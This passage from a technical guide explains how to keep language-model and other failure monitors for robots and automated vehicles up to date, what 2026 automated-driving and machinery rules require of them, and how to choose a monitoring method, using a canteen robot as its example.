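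The cost of a failure limits how many false alarms are worthwhile. Each alarm costs $1.33 in staff time. If each real alarm prevents a breakage that would have cost $10, the alarms save money only if more than 13% of them are real.

The world model also takes time. If the arm waits 3.7 seconds before each pick-up, it loses 185 seconds an hour, or about 5% of its working time.

### Keeping the monitor up to date

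A change to the machine, its surroundings or the monitor can make the monitor's information outdated. The table shows the work each change requires.

| Change | Description | Stored scenes | Tuned monitor | Classifier of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New policy | Repeat trials and revise | Rerun a sample | Retest, retrain if worse | Refit |
| New camera | Repeat trials and revise | Recheck false alarms and record new scenes | Retest, retrain if worse | Refit |
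| New gripper | Repeat trials and revise | Rerun a sample | Retest, retrain if worse | Retest and reset the threshold |
| New site or season | Add the new conditions | Add scenes with checked outcomes | Retest | Retest and reset the threshold |
| New model in the monitor | Repeat the monitor's tests | Re-embed everything and reset the threshold | Tune the new model | No change |

A team also needs to notice when it has forgotten one of these jobs. The simplest safeguard is a program that compares the version number in the capability description with the version running on the robot. If they differ, the program replaces every "normal" verdict with "not tested". This catches a forgotten revision but not a worn gripper, because wear doesn't change the version number.

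For each update, the team can keep a few scenes in which the old and new versions of the robot behave differently. If the new version drops stacked plates that the old one carried safely, a monitor that still classifies the stack as normal is relying on the old version's abilities. Scenes that both versions handle equally well can't reveal this error.

Outcomes in operation also provide evidence. Suppose the fleet's logs show a 2% failure rate for opaque cups over many thousands of pick-ups, and after an update 40 of the next 1,000 fail. At the old rate, about 20 would fail, with a standard deviation of about 4.4, so chance is very unlikely to explain the increase. Ten robots make 1,000 pick-ups in two hours, so the team could find the problem the same day if something other than the policy checks whether each pick-up succeeded.

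Improvements to the robot can also make the monitor's description of it outdated. If a new gripper cuts the failure rate with clear glasses from 35% to 2%, a monitor with the old description will keep raising alarms, nearly all of them false. Because the prompt suggested earlier makes the model copy the line of the description it relied on, the team can count each line's total and real alarms, then retest any line whose share of real alarms drops.

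To catch unannounced changes to a hosted model, the team can submit the same 200 test scenes every night and check whether the verdicts have changed. Each run would cost about $1 at the assumed price.

### What safety rules require

In June 2026, countries in the UN's vehicle-regulation forum approved common rules for automated driving. UN News (2026) reports that the rules require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system for the whole life of an automated driving system. Manufacturers must also show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible, and monitor and report how the vehicles perform on the road.

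The UN Regulation that contains these rules is not yet in force. According to the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating parties object within six months of 30 July 2026.

According to a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), these rules rely less on strict tests with pass marks than on safety management, monitoring in service and a safety case, which is a documented argument that the system is safe. A manufacturer that relies on a language-model monitor would therefore probably have to defend the monitor's error rates in its safety case. The held-out failures, the grounding score and the hourly false alarms would be suitable evidence. A parallel global regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), calls for tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, so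 results from a simulator such as CARLA would not be enough on their own.

In-service monitoring, unlike runtime monitoring, means that the manufacturer collects evidence about its vehicles and reports problems to the authorities. The manufacturer could meet this requirement without a language model in the vehicle, but the two kinds of monitoring can share data. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes duties to report critical and significant occurrences and to record safety-relevant data in the vehicle. A log of the monitor's verdicts, with version numbers, would help explain such an occurrence.

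A proposed amendment from June 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document the limits of each simulation tool and describe how the system responds to failures, including its fallbacks and redundancy. A team whose second monitor shares cameras or a base model with the policy should say so in that description.

The guidance on software changes seems less settled. In May 2026, "system updates and thresholds" was still on a list of topics for the working group, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Until the guidance is clearer, the safest approach is to treat a new prompt, store or set of weights as a change to the vehicle's software, with its own tests and records.

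Countries are moving at different speeds:

- In the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. The current version dates from March 2026.
- In the US, NHTSA (2026) has asked for public comments on the draft global regulation. It is also updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases, work zones and remote assistance. GlobalAutoRegs gives July 2027 as the end of the comment period for that update.
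- China published a mandatory standard in July 2026, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. In some cars the system can hand control back to a person. If that person doesn't take over, the car must carry out a manoeuvre that minimises risk, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

Robots come under different rules. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, due to apply from January 2027, an unplanned physical or digital change that creates a new hazard can count as a substantial modification and require a new safety assessment. The industrial robot standard ISO 10218, revised in 2025, sets reliability levels for safety functions such as protective stops. Showing that a language model meets them would be very hard, so the canteen robot should keep a conventional stop that works when the monitor is wrong or offline.

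### Choosing a method

1. Start with the machine's maturity. If its software changes every week, put a capability description in the prompt, because anything trained will soon be outdated. If its software is stable and it has plenty of nominal data, add a store of past scenes.

2. Count the recorded failures of the current version, by type. With only a handful, put them in the description or let the monitor retrieve them, and keep later ones for testing. With 50 to 100 labelled episodes that include many failures, fine-tuning is worth a trial. Keep the tuned monitor only if it beats a prompted one on held-out runs and still recognises unusual dangers.

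3. List the signals that the machine makes available. If the team can read the policy's activations, a classifier is cheap and fast, and a progress probe needs no failures. If the planner chooses between named manoeuvres, add the chosen one to the prompt, which takes very little work. A world model is worth its cost mainly when the policy can propose several plans and the machine can wait for a choice. With camera images alone, use a separate monitor.

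4. Work out how much time the monitor has. Take the time until harm and subtract the time that the machine needs to respond. For example, a drone flying at 2.5 metres per second towards a hazard 10 metres away needs 1.25 metres to stop if it brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. It must start braking within 3.5 seconds. Compare this with the monitor's slowest answers, not its average. If the monitor is too slow, use a fast detector as the first stage and a controller that keeps fallbacks within reach.

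5. Add one method at a time. Keep it if it catches failures that the existing monitor misses, at a false-alarm rate that staff can handle.

The canteen robot can pause before a pick-up, and its description already includes its main weakness. The team would probably start with a prompted check that includes the object the arm is about to pick up. If nearly all the useful alarms involve clear glasses lit from the side, the team could write a rule that leaves those glasses for staff, or move the lamp.
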